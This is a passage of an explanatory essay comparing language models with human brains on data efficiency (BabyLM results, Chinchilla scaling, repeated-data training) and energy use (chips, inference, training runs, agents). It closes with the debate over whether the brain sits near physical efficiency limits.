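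*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the results. The best model, GPT-BERT, won the 2024 competition. It learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. For comparison, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested Pythia-410M, an ordinary small language model trained on about 300 billion tokens.

| Model or person | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
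|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained for BabyLM | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Pythia-410M | 230 billion | 81% |
| Individual adults | – | about 90% |

GPT-BERT matched Pythia after training on 23,000 times less text. The winners of the first BabyLM challenge also scored higher on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words. Much of the data in ordinary training is therefore unnecessary for learning basic grammar.

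GPT-BERT had help that a child doesn't get. A third of its text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model that had learned from far more text. It also went through its text many times. Since 2025, the rules have allowed only about ten passes, because the organisers consider dozens or hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child.

The gap is much larger for harder grammar. By the age of five, children have heard roughly 50 million words and have nearly adult grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words scored 65% on constructions that linguists consider especially hard to learn from examples. The models did little better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. A better design than GPT-2 might score higher, but other designs have also struggled with similar tests.

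Meaning and everyday knowledge are even harder to learn from little data. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their grasp of meaning and world knowledge improved less than that of models trained on artificial text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the leading models trained on 10 million words as of September 2026. They scored 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, compared with 37.5% for guessing.

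### Why children speed up

Children may also learn more from each word as they get older. Frank analysed vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In a simplified form, his model is:

odds that a child says a given word ∝ age^κ

If children learned the same amount from every word they heard, *κ* would be about 1. Frank found values between 10.6 and 13.3. With *κ* at 11, the odds rise about 24-fold between 18 and 24 months, but only 1.3-fold with *κ* at 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo.

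Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found values of around 1. The models gained steadily from more data but didn't get better at learning. Part of the difference between children and the models may come from children's growing brains and improving speech, rather than from what they have already learned. Researchers can't use parents' reports to separate these causes. If Frank is right, though, the gap between children and models should widen with age, and a single ratio for a whole childhood doesn't show this.

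### Evolution and earlier experience

Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and one objection is that this should count as training.

The genome, at 750 megabytes, is too small to store anything like a trained model. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes uses a full byte for each DNA letter, but a letter needs only two bits.) A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 2,000 gigabytes, almost 2,700 times as much. Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from experience.

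A small genome could still hold a very good method of learning. *35 Thoughts* guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of choices that evolution has optimised, far more than any language model's design does. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards, such as curiosity. That would explain why people need less data, but it wouldn't narrow the gap, because AI developers would still have to find an equivalent.

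A stronger objection is that people bring earlier experience to a new task. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game, then disguised its objects so that ladders, keys and monsters were unrecognizable. Players finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the disguised version. A learning program with no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders did about as well on a similar game with or without some of these cues. Comparing a person's first hour of a game with a program's first hour therefore exaggerates the difference in how well they learn.

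Patel argues that models still need enormous amounts of data after their initial training. Companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. But Patel's evidence about the expert-written examples is mostly job listings and the revenue of companies that sell such data. Developers may buy more data than a model needs to learn a skill, because they may want it to work reliably across thousands of variations of a task.

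### The senses and the choice of what to learn

Children also see, hear, touch and move. Patel estimates that this experience adds up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If we take 100 billion as a middle figure, a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens gets only 100 to 1,000 times as much data as a person.

Measured in bits, children may even get more. Recordings from guinea pigs suggest that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. Counting the second eye as 20% extra, because the two see much the same thing, the total over 200 million waking seconds, or about 12 years, is:

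1.2 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

A training set of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10^14 bits if each token carries four bits of information. The child's visual input is 15 times as large, but much of it is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next.

Patel points out that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else. This is good evidence that vision doesn't make up for the missing text, because people born blind lose most of their sensory data and still learn language and reasoning. But they have touch, hearing and movement, so other physical experience could still play a role. Patel also claims that deaf people take in far fewer than 200 million words. This claim is weaker, because a deaf child in a signing family can see a great deal of language and Patel gives no count.

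Adding pictures hasn't closed the gap for models either. No entry in BabyLM's 2024 image-and-text track beat the organisers' own models. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that such models were still hard to train a year later, and they suspect the track's design may be part of the reason.

Children can also choose what to look at and ask about what they don't understand, whereas a language model gets whatever text comes next. In 2025 BabyLM added a track in which small models could learn from a larger model's feedback on their writing, but scores were generally lower than in the text-only track. Putting easy text before hard text has rarely helped in any year. Bazin and colleagues note that results change substantially when the model's own predictions determine which text or words it practises on. That is closer to what a curious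 child does, so choice may explain part of the gap.

### Learning from a few examples

A trained language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation or programming tool from a few examples in its prompt. One view is that training is slow because it has to build general knowledge, and that learning is fast once the model has that knowledge.

*35 Thoughts* doubted in August 2025 that models really learn from a few examples in a prompt. It argued that if they did, they should be able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must find the rule behind a handful of coloured grids. Perhaps the examples only remind a model of something it already learned. GPT-6 Astra has since solved more than half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without writing out any reasoning, which suggests that models can learn this way, although developers may have trained it on similar puzzles.

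However, models need a lot of data to develop the ability to learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that it didn't develop reliably in BabyLM models. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism behind it appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 19 to 38 times as much text as 100 million words. A model also normally loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, because its parameters haven't changed, whereas a person who learns a new tool at work still knows it the next week.

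### Models that know more than anyone

Language models remember far more facts than any person does, so part of their extra data goes into learning more. Suppose a model trained on 36 trillion tokens knew as much as 1,000 specialists whose fields didn't overlap. That would be 36 billion tokens per specialist, which is 180 times a person's 200 million, rather than 180,000 times. This example is hypothetical, and nobody knows how to count the specialists inside a model, but broader knowledge could explain a large part of the 180,000-fold gap.

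Breadth can't fully explain why models need more data than people, since models trained on 100 million words still fail at grammar that five-year-olds have mastered. *35 Thoughts* also calls it strange that models remember so many facts with far fewer connections than a brain has. It suggests that models learn more shallowly, which saves space but makes the knowledge harder to apply to new problems.

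### Would a bigger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from the same text, and the brain has far more synapses than any known model has parameters. It is therefore natural to ask whether size alone could close the gap. Researchers usually calculate the effect with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the pre-training loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* come from fitting the formula to hundreds of training runs.

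The calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, meaning one that gets the lowest loss from a given amount of computing.

1. Training computing is proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one for the other. The best balance is where a 1% increase in either would reduce the loss equally, which is where αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
2. The loss from having too few parameters, A/N^α, is therefore β/α times the loss from having too little data, B/D^β. Together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
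3. With unlimited parameters, the first part vanishes. A smaller dataset, *D′*, then gives the same total loss as before if B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published values of 0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β*, the saving is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5 times. Patel rounds this to ten.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart and found that those published values were wrong, because DeepMind's software had stopped before it found the best fit. The correction hardly affects Patel's argument, nor does a newer fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026).

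| Constants | α | β | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Chinchilla, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.3511 | 0.4587 | 6.2 times |

Besiroglu and colleagues' result stays between 6.4 and 8.0 when their two exponents move up or down by one standard error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the best ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter under different ways of counting parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An infinitely large model would need about 200 billion tokens to match it, which is still 1,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

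The saving is much larger than tenfold for small models trained on more data than is compute-optimal. Developers often train such models because they are cheaper to run. Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter instead of the compute-optimal 20, or 36 trillion tokens in total. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about 730 billion tokens, and an infinitely large one with about 100 billion. The infinitely large model would therefore need about 350 times less data than Qwen3-8B, which would reduce the gap with a person from 180,000-fold to about 500-fold. This is a rough figure, because Qwen3-8B was trained on different text from Chinchilla and for far longer than any of the runs behind the formula.

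The formula is also least reliable when a model is very large relative to its training data, and this calculation assumes an infinitely large model. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with unusually high losses, all of which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The formula describes one way of training, with little or no repetition of the data, so a better method could have different constants. Finally, loss measures how well a model predicts all kinds of text on average, and a small improvement in loss might bring a large improvement in some skill. Patel's calculation is strong evidence against relying on size alone, but it doesn't limit what new methods could achieve.

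### Is sample efficiency improving?

Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years and thinks most progress has come from more and better data. The computing needed to train a model to a given capability has fallen sixfold a year, but this doesn't show whether Patel is right, because part of the fall could come from better text rather than better learning.

BabyLM gives a cleaner answer because it fixes the amount of text. With 10 million words, the BLiMP score rose from 73% for an early model in this line of research to 80% for the 2023 winner and 81% for the 2024 winner. In 2025, under stricter rules, new entries beat the 2024 winner in the 10-million-word track. Gains in 2026 were small. Yang and colleagues raised the best overall score, which combines nine tests, from 42.02 to 42.25, and the highest score from any other team was 41.80. An AI system called Qiushi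 Engine did the research for them, from reading the literature to running the experiments.

Much larger gains are possible when computing is plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's estimate for a person. More passes over the text and more parameters helped at first, but then the models began to memorise the text instead of learning general patterns. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

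Kim and colleagues fixed this with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The table gives the estimated loss for the best version of each method.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | – |
| More weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
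| The same, averaged over unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best set of models the researchers trained, five with 1.4 billion parameters each, cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The saving held with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest it would stay about the same with more. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained on the output of eight kept 83% of the benefit. The factors in the last two rows can't be multiplied by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula, because both already include the benefit of unlimited parameters.

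The gain was greater when Kim and colleagues taught mathematics to a model that had already learned from general text. Eight copies, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests. One copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, which suggests that some of the data Patel sees developers buying makes up for wasteful training methods.

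People who think the gap will largely disappear expect the next gains to come from world models, which let a system practise in a simulation it has learned. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft entirely from recordings. It did better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It failed badly on games where rewards are rare, scoring 100 on Private Eye, where a person scores about 70,000.

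No one has yet built a world model broad enough to train a general language model in this way. Factors of 5 or 17 are also small compared with a gap that may still be in the hundreds after every fair adjustment. But developers have had little reason to save data while text was easy to get, so the slow progress so far is weak evidence that the gap is permanent. Most methods that work save data by using more computing on each example, so a model that learned from as little text as a child does might need more computing than today's models.

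## How much more energy do AI systems use than a brain?

AI uses much more energy than a brain by some measures and less by others. A brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a single AI chip. But a chatbot's answer to a short question takes only as much energy as a brain uses in a minute, and a person often needs longer than that to write the same answer.

### Power

Nvidia's H100, the chip that xAI used to train its model Grok 4, draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. By Epoch AI's figures, the hardware around each chip doubles that, and cooling and power conversion add another 20%, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip, or 85 brains. Nvidia specifies 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 2,500 watts per chip, or 125 brains.

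The computing hardware at the largest AI data centre, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 52 million human brains use the same amount of power. All the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while eight billion human brains use about 160 gigawatts. These comparisons don't measure efficiency, because one chip can serve many people at once.

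### Energy per operation

At 20 joules a second, Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain works out at:

10^15 / 20 = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

An H100 reaches up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The brain is 36 times as efficient as that. Chips do more operations per joule on shorter numbers. NVIDIA's figures for a whole Rubin data centre imply 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10^13 with 4-bit numbers.

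The table shows the brain's efficiency divided by each chip's, for different estimates of how much computing the brain does. Values below 1 mean the chip is more efficient.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Against H100, 16-bit | Against Rubin, 16-bit | Against Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 10^15 | 36 | 31 | 3.6 |
| 10^17 | 3,600 | 3,100 | 360 |
| 10^21 | 36 million | 31 million | 3.6 million |

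Short numbers may give the fairer comparison with the brain, since a synapse seems to store only about five bits. But all the chip figures assume full speed, which chips rarely reach when they run a language model. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the electricity used by a server with two Nvidia chips running a model with 27 billion parameters. When the model worked on one maths problem at a time, the server used 29.8 joules per token. If each token takes 54 billion FLOP (two per parameter), the server did only 1.8 × 10^9 FLOP per joule.

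The same server was far more efficient with many users. At its highest load, about 20 parallel chat requests, it used 0.92 joules per token, or 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives figures of roughly 100 trillion operations and 0.6 watt-hours (Wh) for an answer from a free chatbot, with the energy figure including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is a similar efficiency, 4.6 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is therefore about 1,000 times as efficient as AI in ordinary use, rather than 36 times.

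### Why brains use so little power

Much of the gap between a chip's full speed and its actual speed comes from moving data. A chip normally keeps a model's parameters in separate memory and has to fetch each one before using it. Each second, a Rubin chip can fetch 9.6 trillion 16-bit parameters and do 4 × 10^15 operations, or about 420 operations per parameter. A single request uses only two operations per parameter, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time unless the chip used each parameter for many requests at once. This is why sharing saves so much energy. *Networking-Aware Energy Efficiency in Agentic AI Inference* (2026) also describes memory access and data movement as a major bottleneck for AI agents.

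The brain stores long-term memories and computes in the same place. Each synapse both stores a weight and applies it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch the weight before using it.

Brains also save energy because most synapses are idle at any given moment. If 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second, the brain uses between 2 × 10^−14 and 2 × 10^−12 joules for each. An H100 at full speed uses 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, within the same range. The brain therefore saves energy by taking fewer steps and moving less data, rather than by using remarkably little energy per step.

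The brain also saves energy by using slow signals. A chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times. Faster switching needs a higher voltage, and the energy used to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. A spike is a change of about 0.1 volts, so a chip running at 0.7 volts would use about 50 times as much energy to charge the same wire. The brain makes up for its slow parts by running billions of them at once. Nobody knows exactly how much each of these features contributes to the brain's efficiency.

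### Chips that imitate the brain

Neuromorphic chips copy some of these features. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses and ran on about 0.07 watts. Matching the brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 390,000 of these chips and 27 kilowatts, as much power as 1,400 brains, without counting the connections between chips. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, has 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Scaled up to the same number of synapses as the brain, it would need 2 megawatts, although it can run much faster than real neurons. The artificial neurons in both systems are far simpler than biological ones.

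IBM's NorthPole, from 2023, does ordinary neural-network arithmetic but has its memory next to the processing units. IBM reported that the chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia chip made with comparable technology. But each NorthPole has only about 224 megabytes of memory, so even a small language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, would need 18 chips. Chips that save energy by staying idle also save less when running language models, which keep nearly all their active parameters in use.

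### How fast efficiency is improving

Conventional chips have been getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, the 31-fold gap between Rubin and the brain at 16 bits would close in about ten years, and the 3.6-fold gap at 4 bits in less than four.

In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather gives a much larger figure, an improvement of about 150-fold since 2016. Doubling every two years would give only a 32-fold improvement in a decade. Shorter numbers probably account for most of the difference, and chipmakers can't repeat that gain many times because four-bit numbers can't be shortened much further.

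Software has improved faster than chips. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* reports that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in 12 months. If chips contributed a factor of 1.4, the remaining factor of about 24 came from other sources, such as better models, fuller use of each machine, and possibly changes in what people ask.

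### The energy to learn

A brain running on 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) over 20 years. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used 310,000 MWh. It multiplies 246 million hours of H100 use by 700 watts, by 2.03 for other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three quarters because chips don't always draw their maximum power. The number of hours is uncertain because it is based largely on vague public statements by xAI.

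The ratio depends on how much of a person's energy use one counts. The last row uses Epoch AI's figures for all the energy used in the United States, divided by its population.

| What counts for the person | Energy over 20 years | People per Grok 4 training run |
|---|---|---|
| Brain (20 watts) | 3.5 MWh | 88,000 |
| Whole body (about 100 watts) | 17.5 MWh | 18,000 |
| Share of all US energy use | 1,600 MWh | 190 |

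Developing a model also takes more computing than its final training run. Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of the research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. If the same was true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took at least as much energy as 350,000 brains use in 20 years. But if the energy for the final run is divided among 88,000 users, each user's share is only what one brain uses in 20 years.

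The training gap could close by about the end of 2030 for a model as capable as Grok 4. This assumes that chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year and that the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year (the rate Ho and colleagues estimated). The energy needed to train such a model would then fall 8.4-fold a year, reaching 3.5 MWh around the end of 2030. That is a long time to extrapolate a sixfold annual improvement. Even if it continued, the newest models wouldn't take less energy to train, because they keep getting bigger.

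### The energy to do a task

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses per task and adjusts them to cover the same parts of the system. For a typical short chatbot answer, five independent estimates, including figures from Google and OpenAI, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The table adds two of Luo and colleagues' measurements and shows how long a brain or a whole body could run on the same energy.

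| Task | Energy, with range (Wh) | Brain | Whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| One image | 1.2 (0.63–13) | 4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Hard maths problem, run alone | 87 | 4.4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Software repair, run alone | 830 | 42 hours | 8 hours |

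AI uses less energy than a brain only on tasks that would take a person longer than the time in the third column. Suppose someone takes an hour to write a 300-word page. Their brain uses 20 Wh, about 60 times as much as a chat answer of similar length. AI uses less energy here because it does far fewer operations, even though each one takes about 1,000 times as much energy as an operation in the brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, 36,000 times Ostrovsky's figure for a chatbot answer.

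The result for mathematics depends on whether the model handles one request at a time or many together. The hard problems come from the AIME, an American school competition that gives students three hours for 15 problems. At 12 minutes per problem, a student's brain uses 4 Wh, while the model uses 87 Wh when handling one request at a time. If each of the model's 10,500 tokens took 0.92 joules, as in shared use, the total would be 2.7 Wh, less than the student's brain uses. That total is optimistic, because long reasoning leaves room for fewer requests on each chip. Partly for this reason, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that long reasoning and agent queries use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones.

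Agents use much more energy because they take many steps and reread their earlier work at each one. Over eight weeks, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Anthropic's Claude Code, which made more than 14,000 calls to the model. About 96% of the tokens it processed were text it had already read. Hausfather estimates that this took 3 kilowatt-hours a day, six times as much as a brain uses and slightly more than a whole body. Bahi's figure for an agent task comes from the same logs, so it doesn't independently confirm Hausfather's estimate. Bahi's figure also depends on how much energy it takes to reread stored text, which no company publishes.

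The energy used by a typical answer is therefore a poor guide to total energy use. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests accounted for about 60% of the energy. Multiplying the energy of a typical request by the number of prompts people typed gave a total about 3.4 times too low. Garland and Heneghan had to assume the mix of tasks, so the exact factor is uncertain, but this method almost certainly underestimates the total.

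### Comparisons with human workers

*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2024) makes the best-known claim that AI is less wasteful than people. It estimates that AI causes 130 to 1,500 times less carbon emissions than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image.

The size of these ratios depends on what the researchers counted for the person. They took a person's total yearly emissions, from heating, travel and everything else, and counted a share in proportion to the time the work takes. If all energy use is counted this way, an American uses about 9,200 watts, 460 times as much as the brain alone. But people keep using that energy when they stop writing. If a company replaces an illustrator with AI, the illustrator's emissions don't disappear, and the AI's emissions are extra.

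A fairer comparison counts only the energy use that changes when someone uses AI. Hausfather's laptop draws about 50 watts, so an hour of writing on it takes 50 Wh, about 150 times as much as a short chat answer. AI saves energy if it shortens someone's time at the computer, but not if they spend the same hour revising prompts. People may also make much more text and many more pictures if AI makes them cheaper. Tomlinson accepts that the choice of comparison matters. In UC Irvine (2023), he says that AI compares well with a human collaborator but is "a train wreck" next to a word processor.

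### Altman's comparison with raising a human

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a broader version of this argument in India in February 2026. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." Altman included in that energy 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a person and a trained model use to answer the same question, and that AI had "probably" already caught up on that measure.

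*Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remarks. The appeal to evolution is the weakest part of the argument because language models learn from text that people wrote, so any energy used in human evolution and culture went into AI as well. Companies also train models to answer questions, which is not why parents raise children.

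A chatbot uses less energy than a brain to write a short answer, even counting the energy spent on learning. If a person works 80,000 hours in a lifetime, the 3.5 MWh their brain used while growing up adds 44 watts to each working hour, raising the brain's 20 watts to 64. For AI, Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh, which includes development, is a little under twice Bahi's 0.34 Wh, which doesn't. A person would then use about 100 times as much energy on an hour's writing as a chatbot would use to do the same work. If development adds the same proportion to a 150 Wh agent task, the total is about 260 Wh, so the agent would still use more energy than the brain of a person who could finish the task in under four hours.

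## Should the brain, or something else, set the ceiling?

AI is less efficient than a brain by some measures and more efficient by others, but neither fact shows how far AI can go. People have proposed several ceilings. Some expect systems trained on human work to level off near human performance. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, argues that the brain is close to the best possible machine of its size and power. His critics start from the laws of physics, which allow far more improvement. Epoch AI and others study limits on the chips, power, data and money developers can get. Each task also has a best possible score.

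Physics limits the number of operations per joule, while a company's budget limits how many joules it can buy. AI could therefore reach one of these ceilings and still be far below another.

### The case that the brain is near a limit

Cannell (2022) asked in *Brain Efficiency* how much more computers could improve once they match the brain. If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could keep improving for about two decades after matching it, or for a much shorter time if AI did the research. If the brain is near the physical limit, AI that equals it will have little to gain from better hardware.

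Cannell's estimate starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit at about 0.02 electronvolts (eV). A switch that used so little energy would be wrong almost half the time, so he assumes 0.1 to 1 eV per bit.

1. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which all use this much energy to pass on a bit. A bit then costs roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) per millimetre, and signals in the brain's wiring cost 0.1 to 1 watt.
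2. A synapse multiplies a signal by a weight. Doing this in analogue form with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles, because fewer would give a noisier answer. At 0.1 eV each (1.6 × 10^−20 joules) and 10^14 operations a second, the brain's synapses need at least 0.16 watts.
3. Cannell takes the brain's actual power as 10 watts, not the usual 20, and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

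He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Running the same circuits a thousand times faster would take a thousand times the power, or 10 kilowatts.

Cannell limits this argument to conventional computers, which erase bits as they work. He also excludes tasks such as multiplying large numbers, where brains are plainly inefficient. Experts already disagreed about the brain's efficiency. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert presumes that evolution has optimised the brain's energy use, because the brain uses so much energy. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

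### Checking the physics

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a reward for checking Cannell's case, which he found persuasive but couldn't check himself. He promised to judge entries on whether they advanced the debate, not on who was right.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), DaemonicSigil, one of the four winners, disputed each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit needs a lot of energy to hold it in place, but a machine could in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication can be done digitally, and the physical minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers that way is under 0.32 eV, compared with thousands of eV in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive coasting through space carries its data any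 distance without using energy.

Cannell replied that almost nobody was developing computers that recover their energy, and that he had never meant to include them. But he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", which narrows his claim from what physics allows to what engineers can build.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist and another winner, examined the energy lost in a chip's wires. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be strong enough to stand out from the noise in a wire. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so chips lose about 500,000 times as much energy in their wires as they need to (500/0.7, squared). Laboratories have built some devices that might avoid this waste, but Byrnes doesn't expect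 them in commercial chips soon. He thinks Cannell's supposed limit matches the losses in real chips by coincidence.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) gives the clearest counterexample, a calculation for 100 metres of ordinary thick coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal. The cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. It therefore uses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below the bottom of Cannell's range. This refutes the claim that the laws of physics set that range, but such a cable wouldn't fit on a chip or in a skull, where matching its efficiency may still be impractical.

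Gietelink Oldenziel ended up "much more skeptical" and called the tile model probably invalid, though he found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. Cannell also predicted that chips of the 2021 type had less than a tenfold gain in energy efficiency left. At the 40% yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured, a tenfold gain takes just under seven years, so chips should pass his limit in about 2028 if the trend continues.

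### A brain that had to fit in a body

Even if the brain did each operation almost perfectly, it might do many that contribute little to thinking. Some readers of *Brain Efficiency* objected that brains and artificial networks could both be wasting most of their operations. One pointed to John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his speed, whose brain presumably used about as much power as anyone else's. His example shows that power alone doesn't determine what a brain can do. Cannell denied that it shows brains could be orders of magnitude more productive, and nobody has a measure of productivity that would settle the disagreement.

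As it evolved, the human brain also had to pass through a birth canal, run on the food people could find and fit in a skull they could carry. By Cannell's figures, it is already three times as large as expected for a primate. Yet the long-finned pilot whale, whose weight is supported by water, has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, against about 20 billion in a person's. Whales haven't built a civilisation, so more neurons don't guarantee more intelligence, but brains can clearly grow larger than a human's.

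A machine doesn't have these limits. Byrnes suggested in the contest thread that even a living brain, if grown in a vat, could be far larger than a person could carry and could be cooled with chilled liquid. Cannell had calculated that a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvins at the same power, but that assumes it loses heat only by radiation. A reader calculated that water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts.

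Another reader thought people might be close to the minimum intelligence for civilisation, because civilisation may have begun soon after the first species became clever enough for it. This is a guess based on a single case, but this idea and the idea that evolution had reached maximum intelligence fit the facts equally well.

A machine can also be worse than nature on one measure and still be more useful. Birds fly a long way per calorie, but an airliner burns cheap fuel and gets from New York to London much sooner. Byrnes makes the same point about electricity. A computer that did a person's work on 1,000 times the brain's power would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The brain's efficiency can still guide engineers, even if the brain isn't the best possible design. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues,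 2026) looks to the brain for design principles.

### Do brain figures tell us what machines need?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the comparison between brains and machines. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. He argues that people see this mistake at once because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Brains and machines also use computation differently, but people know less about how, so comparing their computation seems reasonable.

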